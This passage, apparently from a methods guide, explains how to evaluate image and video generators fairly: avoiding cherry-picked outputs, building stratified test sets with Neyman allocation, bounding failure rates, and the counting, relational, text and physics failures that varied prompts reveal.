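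If a developer publishes an image with the short prompt that a user typed, and an auditor gives that prompt to a version of the model that doesn't rewrite prompts, the published image will probably look better than the new ones, even though nobody selected it. The auditor should therefore use the same product as the developer or ask for the rewritten prompt. Researchers can also measure the effect of rewriting separately. In *Towards Unified Evaluation of Prompt Enhancers for Video Generation* (2026), 60 trained experts compared videos made from rewritten prompts with each other and with videos made from the original prompts.

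Rewriting prompts can favour one model even when the testers disclose it. For The Markup's *How we tested AI generated dance videos* (2026), journalists used ChatGPT to standardise their prompts for all the video generators, but followed OpenAI's prompt guide for Sora 2. Other companies publish their own guides, so the wording may have suited Sora 2 best. The journalists say that they didn't tailor prompts to each model, and that they asked only for single dancers so that a failure would reflect the difficulty of the movement rather than the number of people. Readers can take both choices into account because the article states them.

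Missing results are the hardest obstacle. An auditor can generate more outputs from a prompt to estimate what the rejected ones looked like, but can't rerun a prompt that nobody published or test a model version that nobody outside the company has seen. On Chatbot Arena, Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had stopped appearing in comparisons, but the official list of retired models included only 47. They recommend publishing a complete list of removals and setting a public limit on how many versions a developer can test privately at once, for example three.

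### Rules that make a selection harder

Researchers can save auditors much of this work by registering, in a dated record, the prompts, the number of outputs and the reasons for excluding any before they generate anything. They should also specify how they will handle refused requests and blank images. Registration is weaker if developers choose the prompts, because they can try a thousand in private and register the hundred that worked. It is safer if someone else draws the prompts from a record of real use after the developers have finished the model.

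The seeds should also be chosen by a rule. Someone who publishes the images for seeds 4, 19 and 733 could have picked them from a thousand, but consecutive seeds starting at zero leave little room for choice. *Enhancing Creative Generation on Stable Diffusion-based Models* (2025) shows uncurated images for seeds 0 to 11 from two fast image generators, and for seeds 0 to 17 from two others. However, some seeds have consistent quirks, such as producing grayscale pictures, so it is better to use different seeds for different prompts than the same dozen throughout.

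Making one image per prompt removes the opportunity to pick the best. It also gives a more precise average for the same number of images. Suppose again that the standard deviation is 15 points, and that half of the variance comes from the prompt and half from the seed. Making one image from each of 100 prompts then gives a standard error of 1.5 points, while making ten images from each of ten prompts gives 3.5.

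When researchers have room to show only a few outputs, they can pick them at random. For *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026), a paper on language models, the researchers saved 1,024 texts from each model and drew the printed examples at random, without inspecting them first. They left in stray symbols and other debris. If researchers don't save the texts first, they can keep generating new ones until they like the examples. Even with saved texts, they can repeat the random draw unless they also fix its seed in advance.

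The most useful rule is to release everything. Meta did this in 2024 with *Movie Gen Video Bench*, a set of 1,003 prompts published with Movie Gen's "non cherry-picked" videos for them. The prompts cover human activity, animals, nature, physics and unusual subjects, with different amounts of motion. Other developers can run the same prompts and compare their videos with Meta's.

An auditor can use the release to reweight the subjects or leave out one group at a time, and can recruit new judges without Meta's help. But Meta wrote or chose the prompts, and only someone who can run Movie Gen can test whether the released videos are typical of what those prompts produce.

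## How to build a stratified test set

A random sample of a model's outputs can contain very few images of an uncommon kind. If 1% of prompts are for a scene in an operating theatre, a random sample of 300 images will include three such scenes on average, and about one sample in 20 will include none. Researchers can guarantee enough of them with stratified sampling, which means dividing the prompts into groups, called strata, in advance and sampling each group separately.

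### The procedure

1. Name the target population, such as the first image that users get when they ask a particular model for a photograph in English. A real-or-generated test also needs photographs for comparison, so it has to exclude requests for dragons.
2. Choose the strata before generating anything. Each prompt must belong to exactly one stratum, which usually means adding one for "everything else". Researchers should sort the prompts, not the finished pictures. Otherwise, if a model draws two people when the prompt asks for a crowd, its failure at crowds disappears into another stratum.
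3. Give each stratum a weight equal to its share of the target population.
4. Draw prompts at random within each stratum.
5. Fix the number of outputs per prompt, usually one, and keep all of them.
6. Within each stratum, use as many human-made items as generated ones, showing the same sorts of scene.
7. Report the results for every stratum beside the weighted mean, with the number of images in each.

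The test of US intelligence analysts shows how to do step 6. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* used 50 written descriptions, each matched to one photograph and one generated image. The 100 images comprised 25 portraits, 25 full-body shots, 25 posed groups and 25 candid groups. The team split them into two halves with the same mix, for use before and after the training course. But the generated images came from the 450 that Kamali and colleagues had picked by hand, and balancing the scene types can't undo the effect of that selection.

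Making several images per prompt is a worthwhile way to reduce the effect of the seed when everyone uses the same prompts. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) estimates that scores based on one image per prompt varied by about 1.3 points for one generator and 2.4 for another, and that averaging four images halves that variation. But extra images don't show how a model would do on other prompts.

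Prompts written from the same template also tend to give similar results. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) explains the standard correction, which divides the number of items by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Here m is the number of items in each cluster, such as the images from one prompt or template, and ρ is the correlation between their results. With four images per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, 300 images give about as much information as 120 independent ones.

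### The weighted mean and its standard error

Let W_h be the weight of stratum h, n_h the number of generated images tested in it, and r_h the share of those images that judges take for real. The overall fooling rate and its variance are then

estimate = sum of W_h × r_h

variance = sum of W_h² × S_h² / n_h

S_h is the standard deviation of the results within the stratum, and the standard error is the square root of the variance. If a different judge labels each image, S_h² is the stratum's true fooling rate times one minus that rate. *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) also includes a correction for strata with a limited number of items, but this correction hardly matters for a generator that can make unlimited images.

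The number of images in each stratum doesn't have to match its weight. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, prove that the estimate is unbiased for any choice of strata and any division of the items among them, as long as each stratum gets at least one. The argument has three steps:

1. Researchers draw at random within each stratum, so over many repetitions the average of r_h is the stratum's true rate.
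2. The weights are fixed, so the average of the weighted sum is the weighted sum of the true rates.
3. The strata cover the whole population without overlapping, so this sum is the true mean.

A team can therefore test 100 portraits and 100 scenes with text without biasing the overall result, even if users ask for portraits far more often, as long as the weights are right. In the earlier example, portraits make up 50% of the images, groups of people 30% and scenes with text 20%, with fooling rates of 50%, 30% and 10%. If the team mistakenly sets the weights at 40%, 30% and 30%, its estimate will average 32% instead of the true mean of 36%, however many images it tests.

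### Dividing 300 images among the strata

In 1934, Jerzy Neyman published a rule for dividing a fixed number of items among strata to make the overall estimate as precise as possible. The number of items in each stratum is proportional to W_h × S_h, where W_h is the stratum's share of the population and S_h is the standard deviation of results within it, so large strata and strata with varied results get more items.

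Morikawa and colleagues show how to reach this division one image at a time. Adding an image to a stratum that already has n_h images reduces the variance by W_h² × S_h² / (n_h × (n_h + 1)). If each new image goes to the stratum where it reduces the variance most, the final division is the best possible.

In the example, S_h is 0.50 for portraits, 0.46 for groups and 0.30 for scenes with text. Multiplying by the weights gives 0.250, 0.137 and 0.060, so Neyman's rule divides 300 images into about 168, 92 and 40. The table compares this with other ways of using 300 images, each labelled by a different judge.

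| Method | Portraits | Groups | Scenes with text | Standard error of the mean | Standard error for scenes with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | About 150 | About 90 | About 60 | 2.8 points | About 3.9 points |
| In proportion to the weights | 150 | 90 | 60 | 2.6 points | 3.9 points |
| Neyman's rule | 168 | 92 | 40 | 2.6 points | 4.7 points |
| Equal numbers | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2.9 points | 3.0 points |

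Neyman's rule is barely better than dividing the images in proportion to the weights, and neither improves much on a simple random sample. Proportional division removes only the variation between strata, which is 11% of the total here. The rest comes from differences between judges and between images in the same stratum.

*Sampling via Gaussian Mixture Approximations* (2025) cites the general result that, for a very large population, sampling each stratum in proportion to its weight gives a smaller variance than simple random sampling. If every stratum has the same mean, the two variances are equal. A team that chooses unhelpful strata therefore loses almost no precision.

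Liu and colleagues found gains of a similar size when testing language models, including some that interpret images. They grouped questions by how much a smaller model's answers varied, because questions that a small model answers inconsistently are often hard for a larger one too. In one set of experiments, dividing the sample in proportion to group size reduced the average squared error to 91% of that from simple random sampling. An approximation to Neyman's rule reduced it to 84%, and the exact rule, which requires knowing all the results in advance, reduced it to 83%. In the image example, the figures are 89% with proportional division and 87% with Neyman's rule.

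Much larger gains are possible when the strata predict the results well. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, report efficiency gains of up to tenfold on collections of images, after grouping the images by how well the model was predicted to do on each. Doing this for a real-or-generated test would require software that predicts which images will fool people. Readers would also learn little about what the model does badly from groups such as "images with a predicted fooling rate of 20% to 30%".

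With familiar categories like portraits and text, the main benefit of stratifying is that uncommon kinds of image get measured at all. Operating theatres make up 1% of prompts, and researchers could reserve 30 of the 300 images for them while increasing the standard error for everything else by only about 5%.

### When nobody knows how much results vary

Neyman's rule needs S_h, which researchers don't know until they have tested some images. They can estimate it with a small pilot, but the estimate can be misleading. If they test ten scenes with text, there is about a one in three chance that none fools its judge, which makes S_h look like zero. Neyman's rule would then give that stratum no more images. *Adaptive multi-wave sampling for efficient chart validation* (2025) warns that estimates of the variation are volatile in small samples and that the rule can cut a stratum's allocation to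 zero.

To avoid this problem, Morikawa and colleagues repeatedly draw a plausible value for the variation in each stratum, from a range that narrows as results come in, instead of relying on a single estimate. A stratum with few results sometimes gets a high value, and therefore more items. On real online comments, their method's squared error was about 7% to 14% lower than with equal numbers in each stratum. Rules that relied on a small pilot could do more than ten times worse than the ideal division.

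For simple tests of images, such methods may not be worth the trouble. S_h stays between 0.3 and 0.5 for any fooling rate from 10% to 90%, so dividing the images in proportion to the weights is usually close to the best choice. Cost can matter more. If testing one item in a stratum costs c_h, the best number of items from that stratum is proportional to W_h × S_h / √c_h. All else equal, a test should therefore include half as many clips if they cost four times as much to judge.

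### Looking for failures

In the example, Neyman's rule assigns the fewest images to scenes with text, partly because judges recognise nine out of ten of them as generated. The results therefore vary little, and a few images are enough to estimate the average. But researchers who want to know what goes wrong in these scenes need more images of them.

Suppose a model has a fault that appears in 2% of the images in one stratum, and nobody knows which stratum. The chance of seeing the fault at least once in n images from that stratum is 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

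| Stratum with the fault | Chance of seeing it with Neyman's rule | Chance of seeing it with equal numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Portraits | 97% | 87% |
| Groups | 84% | 87% |
| Scenes with text | 55% | 87% |
| Average | 79% | 87% |

Using equal numbers of images from each stratum works better because each extra image in a stratum raises the chance of finding a failure by less than the one before. Moving 68 images from portraits to the other strata lowers that chance by ten percentage points for portraits but raises it by 32 for scenes with text. If the researchers already suspect that the model does poorly on scenes with text, they should test even more of those.

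Test sets designed to find weaknesses often have an equal or nearly equal number of prompts for each category. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) has 100 prompts for each of eight levels of complexity. *FineGRAIN* (2025) has 25 to 30 handwritten prompts for each of 27 types of failure. Its team identified these types by analysing users' complaints, and tested five images per prompt.

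*FailureAtlas* (2025) searches for failures automatically, using what it has learned about a model's errors to decide what to try next. This search should find more failures than a fixed set of the same size, but the share of failures among its images doesn't measure how often ordinary users see them. Researchers who also want the average failure rate can use part of their budget for the search and keep a separate random sample to estimate it.

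### What it means to find no failures

If a test finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be above zero. Suppose the rate is p and the images are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n images is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, we set this chance to 5%:

1. (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
2. n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3
3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n.

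If none of n samples fails, the failure rate is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence. This "rule of three" is common in medicine. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 when a trial has found no cases of a side effect. It also advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. Thoroughness matters for images too, because a judge who has one second per picture will miss most errors in the background.

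The rule applies to each stratum separately, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for age and gender groups in drug trials. If a model has no failures in 300 random images, its overall failure rate is probably below 1%. But it could still fail every time on a kind of scene that makes up 0.5% of use. If it has no failures in the 40 scenes with text that Neyman's rule allots, its failure rate on such scenes could still be as high as 7.5%. With no failures in 100 such scenes, the limit falls to 3%.

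The images also have to be independent. If researchers make five images from each of 60 prompts and find no failures, the limit is 3/300, or 1%, only if images from the same prompt are no more alike than images from different prompts. If images from the same prompt always succeed or fail together, there are only 60 independent results, and the limit is 5%. If their correlation is 0.5, the earlier correction gives 100 effective images and a limit of about 3%, although *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* warns that this use of the correction is only an approximation.

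Researchers should also say whether they are counting prompts or images. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* describes a safety test in which a language model responded five times to each of 328 prompts, and 4 prompts led to a problem. That puts the rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%. But the report on the test didn't give the number of bad responses out of the 1,640, so readers can't work out how often a user would get one.

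### Who should set the weights?

Developers have a good case for setting the weights themselves, because only they have full records of what people ask for. Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this at Tencent, which runs the messaging app Weixin. *WeGenBench* divides 2,000 general prompts into 16 scenarios that don't overlap, with the number in each based on real traffic. Portraits and people make up 19.7% of the Chinese prompts, while no scenario exceeds 11% of the English ones. A model that is unusually good at portraits would therefore do better on the Chinese set, even if it understood both languages equally well.

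Liang and colleagues set a minimum number of prompts for each scenario and deliberately kept difficult ones, such as scenes that defy common sense. To estimate how a model performs in typical use, readers would need to reweight the results by each scenario's share of real traffic.

Weighting the test set by real use can also flatter a model. People who learn that it garbles lettering stop asking for shop signs, so scenes with text get a smaller weight. If the next version renders text perfectly, requests for signs may rise, changing the weights along with the model. Weights from a single company also reflect that company's customers, who may not want the same pictures as the people a forger hopes to deceive.

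Outsiders could set the weights instead, or give every stratum the same weight. Nobody could then accuse the developer of choosing favourable weights, but equal weights represent a population only if people ask for everything equally often. *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026) has 500 short prompts and 500 long ones, to serve both beginners and professionals. This split is reasonable, but it doesn't measure how many users write long prompts. Moeßner and Adel found a detection accuracy of 74% for short prompts and 85% for long ones. At those rates, a half-and-half mix would give 79.5%, while a mix with one short prompt in eight would give 83.6%.

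It is probably best to fix the main weights before seeing any results and to show how much other weights would change the mean. Suppose experts agree only that portraits make up 40% to 60% of use, scenes with text 10% to 30%, and groups the rest. With the fooling rates in the example, the mean could then be anywhere from 32% to 40%. That range is more informative than a single figure of 36%, and readers who know their own needs can calculate their own mean from the results for each stratum.

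### Which features should define the strata?

Strata based on subjects, such as animals or food, are easy to understand and can be weighted using usage records. But an image's subject may have little to do with how hard the image is to make. *How to Distinguish AI-Generated Images from Authentic Photographs* (2024) suggests other features that affect how easily people recognise a generated image, including the complexity of the pose, the detail in the background, the number of people and the size of their faces.

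Types of failure are more useful to developers because they show what to fix. But a set like *FineGRAIN*'s, with prompts written to provoke particular failures, can't show how often those failures occur in ordinary use. Its categories also come from complaints about existing models, so they could miss new kinds of failure.

*VISTAR* (2025) starts from the user instead, with 2,345 main prompts covering 28 pairings of a type of user with something that user cares about, such as a graphic designer with text quality. This helps a designer choose a model, but several types of user could want the same picture, so it is harder to estimate what share of real use each pairing represents.

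Adding more strata gives more detail but leaves fewer images in each. When Liu and colleagues compared two, three, five and eight strata, five gave the most precise overall results. In their explanation, two strata mixed easy and hard questions, while eight left too few questions in each for reliable estimates. The best number of strata for images could be different, especially if readers want a result for every stratum.

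Subjects with known weights are usually the better choice for estimating an average. Researchers can still label each prompt with its difficult features and report the results for those features separately. They should assign the labels before seeing any answers, because someone who can regroup the images afterwards can usually find a grouping that hides a weakness.

### Hands, text and crowds in the same picture

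An image of a street protest may include hands, lettering and a crowd, so it would belong to three strata if each feature had its own. Researchers could instead make a stratum for every combination of features. Three features, each present or absent, give eight combinations, which is manageable, but ten give 1,024.

Combinations of features are worth testing because a model can handle each feature alone and still fail when they occur together. Kamath and colleagues tested prompts that each contained three to ten elements, counting objects, attributes and relationships. The best models got up to 85.3% of these elements right, but no model got more than 35.8% of whole prompts right. If each element had an 85.3% chance of success, independently of the others, the average for whole prompts would be about 38%. The elements therefore may not interfere with one another much, but the small chances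 of failure add up. These results measure how well models follow prompts, but the same arithmetic would apply to visible mistakes that reveal an image as generated.

A random sample can also miss rare combinations. If hands appear in 40% of prompts, text in 20% and crowds in 10%, and each appears independently of the others, all three appear together in 0.8% of prompts, or two or three in 300.

The argument against measuring combinations is that it takes many more images. Suppose researchers divide 300 images equally among the eight combinations of hands, text and crowds. If they compare the 150 images with text to the 150 without, the difference has a standard error of at most about 6 percentage points. But to find out whether text does more harm when the image also contains a crowd, they have to compare two such differences, each based on half of the images. The standard error is then up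 to about 12 points, and reducing it to 6 would take 1,200 images.

As a compromise, Liang and colleagues assign each prompt to one scenario but allow it several tags, such as spatial relationships or complex interactions. The average prompt has nearly three tags. The scenarios don't overlap, so researchers can use them to calculate a weighted mean. The tags help to locate weaknesses, but adding up their results would count some images more than once. If a particular combination matters, such as readable placards in a crowd, researchers can give it its own stratum and merge less important strata.

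### When the test set becomes a training target

Once a fixed set of prompts is public, developers can train on it or adjust their settings to suit it. *PromptRL* (2026) reports that a model trained to do well on the original GenEval scored 0.92 on the usual prompts but only 0.81 on rewordings with the same meaning. Stable Diffusion 3 without such training did at least as well on the reworded prompts.

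Developers can overfit to a test set by choosing settings that suit it, even without training the model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DynT2I-Eval*, drew four sets of 500 prompts from the same source and tried 26 combinations of settings for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on one set. Ranked by one automatic scorer, the best combination on that set came 22nd on average on the other three sets. The top five averaged about 13th there, roughly what we would expect if their success had been luck. For a version of FLUX.2, the best of 24 combinations stayed between third and sixth place on the other sets, but its advantage over the default settings disappeared.

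Wang and colleagues therefore keep the procedure fixed and change the prompts. They split nearly 15,000 detailed image descriptions into parts, such as subject, surroundings and lighting, and recombine these at random according to fixed rules. This can produce about a trillion combinations, so memorising prompts is hardly practical. But new prompts make scores harder to compare between rounds, because one round may happen to be more difficult. Researchers can address this by running older models on the new prompts, although companies may have withdrawn some of those models.

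The organiser could also keep the prompts secret, but then outsiders couldn't check whether they were fair. Publishing the strata, weights and sampling rules in advance, and the prompts after each round, would keep most of the benefits of both approaches. Developers would still know which kinds of scene to train for. If the strata cover what people ask for, this training should also improve the model for its users.

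## Failures that varied test sets bring out

A generated picture can look unreal, or it can look real but not match its prompt, like a lifelike picture of six apples generated from a prompt for seven. Researchers call a picture faithful if it matches its prompt. Judges in a real-or-generated test don't see the prompts, so they can't tell which pictures are unfaithful, and a model may score better by not following a difficult prompt. If it generates two people at a stall from a prompt for a packed market, it has fewer faces and hands to get wrong.

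### Counting, positions and attributes

Current image models are good at drawing the objects a prompt names, but they often break rules about groups of objects. *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026) tested commercial models on prompts with such rules. The pictures were correct in only 31% of checks when a prompt required equal numbers of two kinds of object, and in 33% when it required a fixed multiple, such as twice as many cups as plates. The models usually met requirements about single objects and pairs.

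In *LogicVal*, Abraham, Alirezaie and Rahnama (2026) found a similar gap with scenes of coloured spheres, cubes and cylinders. They gave 509 prompts, each in a short and a long wording, to four generators, including OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image. They made one picture per prompt, and two people labelled the objects in all 3,887 pictures. The best model scored 98% on rules about single objects, such as including a red one, but only 53% on conditional rules about several objects, for example that only red objects may stand to the right of another object.

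Success fell much further when a prompt combined several rules. The best model satisfied 84% of prompts with one rule but 20% of those with three or six. If each rule independently had an 84% chance of success, we would expect 59% with three rules and 35% with six. In GenEval 2, by contrast, the low scores for whole prompts were about what independent failures would produce.

The rules in LogicVal may interfere with one another, but the longer prompts probably also contained harder rules. Rules about how several objects relate made up 28% of the single-rule prompts, while the longer prompts drew from nine classes of rules, four of which were about such relations. There were also only 50 longer prompts that a picture could satisfy.

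Gemini-3-Pro-Image returned no picture for 185 of its 1,018 prompts (18%), and the success rates are averages over only the pictures that were returned. A model that satisfied 80% of the prompts it answered but left 18% unanswered would have a success rate of about 65% over all prompts.

Abraham and colleagues told the models to draw an empty scene when a prompt contradicted itself. The best model did so for 23% of these prompts. The team had used a logic program to identify the contradictions, which is a useful precaution. *GenOlympiad* (2026), a collection of hard prompts, includes one that asks for a still life of exactly eight objects but names ten. It records GPT-Image-2's picture as correct, although no picture could match the whole description.

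The older GenEval test measures separately three skills that these prompts combine: counting, placing objects and attribute binding (giving each object its own colour or other property). *Nucleus-Image* (2026), a report by the developers of the generator of that name, gives these scores out of 1.

| Model | Counting | Position | Attribute binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1 (high quality) | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
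| Qwen-Image | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Nucleus-Image | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.71 |

All three models scored 0.99 when the prompt asked for a single object. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey, concludes that counting and precise positioning remain the weakest skills of even the best models. The table only partly supports this, since attribute binding was the weakest skill for GPT Image 1 and Nucleus-Image. GenEval's checking software also rejects some correct pictures, so a low score in one column may partly reflect those errors. The best overall score has still risen from 0.61 in 2023, when GenEval appeared, to 0.87 for Nucleus-Image and Qwen-Image.

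*DynEval* (2026) compared 36 models on 42 kinds of prompt. Counting got rapidly worse as prompts added objects and attributes, and even the most capable models struggled with unusual camera viewpoints. The benchmark's score combines faithfulness to the prompt with realism. That suits someone who wants a single ranking, but a low score could mean either that the image doesn't match the prompt or that it looks unrealistic.

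Most of these compositional failures lower only faithfulness to the prompt. A picture with the blue cube on the wrong side of the red one looks as real as one with the cubes placed correctly.

### A hundred raccoons

Models do much worse when a prompt asks for dozens of objects. *NumBench* (Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues, 2026) has 640,000 prompts for between 1 and 100 objects from 1,600 categories, with every number equally common. Its score is 1 for an exact count and falls in proportion to the error, so 40 raccoons instead of 50 would score about 0.8. On prompts for a single kind of object, the freely available FLUX.2 [dev] averaged 0.56 for 1 to 25 objects and 0.08 for 76 to 100. No commercial system scored above 0.16 in the highest range. The OpenAI pictures came from DALL-E 3 in early 2025, so they don't show what GPT-Image-2 can do.

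The team proposes that objects partly go missing because they land on top of each other:

1. Suppose a picture has room for M separate objects at the size the model draws them.
2. The model puts each of n objects in a random spot, regardless of where the others are.
3. A given spot stays empty with probability (1 − 1/M)ⁿ, so the expected number of filled spots is M × [1 − (1 − 1/M)ⁿ].
4. Objects in the same spot merge into one. If n is small compared with M, the picture ends up short by about n(n − 1)/(2M) objects.

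The shortfall therefore grows roughly with the square of the number requested. A picture with room for 100 objects would lose 0.4 objects if 10 were requested, 10.5 if 50 were and 37 if 100 were. The theory also predicts that asking for a grid will help, because a grid keeps objects apart. Prompts for a grid did score higher (0.45) than prompts for a natural scene (0.31) or a random arrangement (0.32).

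But collisions can't explain most of the collapse. In the example, a prompt for 100 objects would still score 0.63, far above what any tested system achieved in that range. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown collisions to be the only cause.

Some of the collapse may come from the test itself. Software counted the objects, and its counts correlated with human counts at over 0.8 for up to 50 objects but only about 0.4 above 75, where people also disagreed with each other. Half of the prompts also contained words such as "blurry", "merged" or "cropped", which make the objects harder to count even if the model follows the prompt. The team treats results above 50 objects as a stress test and describes the set as diagnostic, not as an estimate of everyday use. Three-quarters of the prompts ask for more than 25 objects, which few users do.

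A wrong count alone doesn't make a picture look unreal, since few viewers would know that a flock should have had 60 birds. But merged animals with shared legs affect both the count and the realism, making the picture look less real.

### Familiar and unfamiliar scenes

In 2022, Conwell and Ullman tested DALL-E 2 on 15 simple relations, such as "on", "under" and "helping", in *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*. For each relation, they drew pairs of objects or characters at random from a list of 12, which gave 75 prompts. They took the first 18 pictures for each prompt and asked 169 people to select the ones that matched it. On average, people selected only 22% of the pictures.

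People accepted an average of 42% of the pictures for "touching", the highest rate of any relation, but they accepted 87% for a child touching a bowl and only 11% for a monkey touching an iguana. Conwell and Ullman suspected that DALL-E 2 hadn't learned what touching means, and that pictures containing a child and a bowl simply tend to show the child touching it. If they had chosen natural-sounding pairs instead of drawing them at random, they might have concluded that the model understood the relation.

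Fu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models*, gave DALL-E 3 the same prompts as DALL-E 2. They reworded 25 of them, mainly because DALL-E 3 refused words like "kicking". Agreement rose for every relation tested. For "on", "in" and "near", it rose from less than 40% to above 80%.

The team then swapped the roles in 30 prompts, so that a tiger chasing a rabbit became a rabbit chasing a tiger. DALL-E 3 did significantly worse on the swapped versions, especially for "chasing", "on" and "in". For "near" and "touching", the order made almost no difference, as expected, since swapping the objects doesn't change the meaning. The team had also chosen a style setting that suited the swapped prompts, so the gap could have been wider with the other setting. Most prompts that combined two relations also gave poor results.

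The swapped prompts are good evidence that unusual scenes are harder, because each pair contains the same objects and the same relation. They don't show that the cause is the number of similar pictures in the training data. Neither team could count those pictures, and OpenAI hadn't disclosed even the size of DALL-E 2's training set. As a substitute, Fu and colleagues used each prompt's probability according to GPT-3, a language model. More probable prompts produced more matching pictures, but the correlation was 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. It could also be due to chance, because the calculation treated 600 pictures as independent although they came from 60 prompts.

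A better test would use a generator with public training data. Researchers could count how often each object and combination of objects occurs in the captions, then compare how well the generator draws rare and common combinations that are equally complicated.

Rare scenes mainly lower faithfulness, because a model can produce a lifelike picture of the common version instead, such as a tiger chasing a rabbit when the prompt was for the reverse. Rare objects can also lower realism. A model trained on few pictures of oboes may put the keys in impossible places, although only people who know the instrument would notice.

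Models may also do worse on regions and cultures that are rare in their training data. StyleGAN2, for instance, generated more convincing White faces, which dominated its training photographs, than other faces. Researchers could look for similar gaps between places by prompting a model for a kitchen, street or wedding in Lagos, Lima and Oslo, and then repeating the prompts without naming a place. The prompts without a place would show which country the model depicts by default. The resulting pictures could be realistic and match the prompt, yet be unlike what most of the world's users had in mind.

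When prompts name a place, the choice of judges matters as much as the choice of prompts. Someone from Oslo may accept as a photograph a Lagos street with the wrong number plates and shop names, which someone from Lagos would spot at once. A test that recruits all its judges in one country would underestimate how often people elsewhere recognise pictures of their own surroundings as generated.

### Text and working parts

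Garbled lettering used to be one of the surest signs of a generated image. In April 2025, Högemann and colleagues still had to leave text out of their pictures. Newer models render text much better, but some still lag behind. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) lists T2I-CoReBench text-rendering scores of 86.4 out of 100 for OpenAI's GPT-Image-1, 86.3 for Google's Nano Banana and only 65.7 for LongCat-Image.

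The testing setup can change such scores greatly. Qwen-Image's published text score was 85.5, but it got 65.0 when the paper's team ran the test. Its score for giving several attributes to objects rose from 79.6 to 91.0. Text went from being Qwen-Image's greatest strength in the published results to its greatest weakness in the team's test.

We need judgments of realism to find out whether text still reveals that a picture is generated. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, tested pictures of the sort people submit as evidence in consumer disputes. They collected 200 real photographs, 20 in each of ten categories, and avoided professional-looking ones. GPT-4o turned each photograph into a prompt, and six generators made one picture from every prompt, with no selection afterwards. Each of 136 people then judged ten real and ten generated pictures. The table shows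 four of the categories.

| Category | Real photographs called generated | Generated pictures taken for real | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipts and lists | 51% | 29% | 60% |
| Electronics damage | 31% | 43% | 63% |
| Environmental damage | 39% | 28% | 67% |
| Product defects | 28% | 35% | 69% |

On average, people were less accurate with receipts than with any other category. The fooling rate for generated receipts was among the lowest, at 29%, but people also called more than half of the real receipts generated. They may have learned that AI is bad at text and started to distrust any document with small or smudged print. Someone who looked only at the results for generated pictures would miss these errors and conclude that people can still recognize generated pictures by their text.

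Each category received only about 70 to 390 judgments, so the exact order could change in a new test. The receipts probably still contained usable signs, because Google's AI model Gemini 3 Flash classified 90% of the receipt pictures correctly, its best result in any category.

Whether people recognised a picture as generated depended more on the generator than on the category. They recognised 93% of the pictures from Qwen-Image-Plus but 48.5% of those from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. The figures for receipts are averages over all six generators, so receipts from the best generator may fool people far more often than 29% of the time.

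Errors in an image's text can lower its realism, its faithfulness to the prompt, or both. Illegible lettering on a bakery sign lowers both, while a crisp sign with the wrong name looks real but doesn't match the prompt. Objects that couldn't work, such as the guitar with slack strings in the pictures Kamali and colleagues tested, mostly lower realism, and only for people who look closely.

### Light, motion and cause

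Physical mistakes are easiest to find with prompts that have only one correct outcome. One prompt in *GenOlympiad* describes a laptop hiding a desk lamp, the only source of light. The picture must not show the lamp, but the glow and shadows must fall where the lamp would cast them. GPT-Image-2 did this correctly, but Seedream, a rival generator, did not. A single prompt can't show that one model is generally better at lighting, especially in a collection that sorts some of its prompts by what GPT models do well.

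Video offers many more chances to break the laws of physics, as Runway's own list of Gen-4.5's weaknesses shows. Researchers could test for such mistakes by filming real events, such as a ball rolling behind a box, and giving the model only the opening frames. The rest of the film shows what should have happened. They could vary the speed of the ball or the width of the box to find out when the model starts to fail.

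Some of these mistakes would not lower the fooling rate. Viewers notice a ball that disappears, but a kick that scores when it should have missed can look completely natural. The second mistake hardly matters to someone who wants an impressive clip, but it is the more serious one for someone who wants to predict where a ball will go, because nothing in the clip looks wrong.

### Art styles in 2024

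Researchers can also vary artistic style while keeping the subject the same. For *Organic or Diffused*, Ha, Passananti and colleagues (2024) collected 280 works by 53 artists in seven styles. They picked ten works at random from each style, had software describe them, and gave the descriptions to five generators, including DALL-E 3 and Midjourney v6. They cropped signatures from the human works so that these wouldn't reveal which works were human. The table shows how accurately people told human works from generated ones in five of the styles.

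| Style | General public | Professional artists |
|---|---|---|
| Cartoon | 64% | 82% |
| Photography | 63% | 76% |
| Watercolour | 56% | 71% |
| Sketch | 55% | 70% |
| Oil or acrylic | 57% | 66% |

Professional artists would have looked 16 points better on a test of cartoons alone than on a test of oil paintings. Many of them may have known cartoons best, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that the generators were better at oils. The artists were volunteers from social media, and 82% of them said they felt confident about cartoons. The study's software detectors showed no notable difference between styles, which fits this explanation, although software and people rely on different features.

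Thirteen artists experienced at spotting AI pictures did best, with 83% accuracy overall. They were frustrated mostly by human works they had called AI-generated. In one painting, the shadow of a window latch didn't line up with the latch, and the experts took the painter's mistake for a sign of AI.

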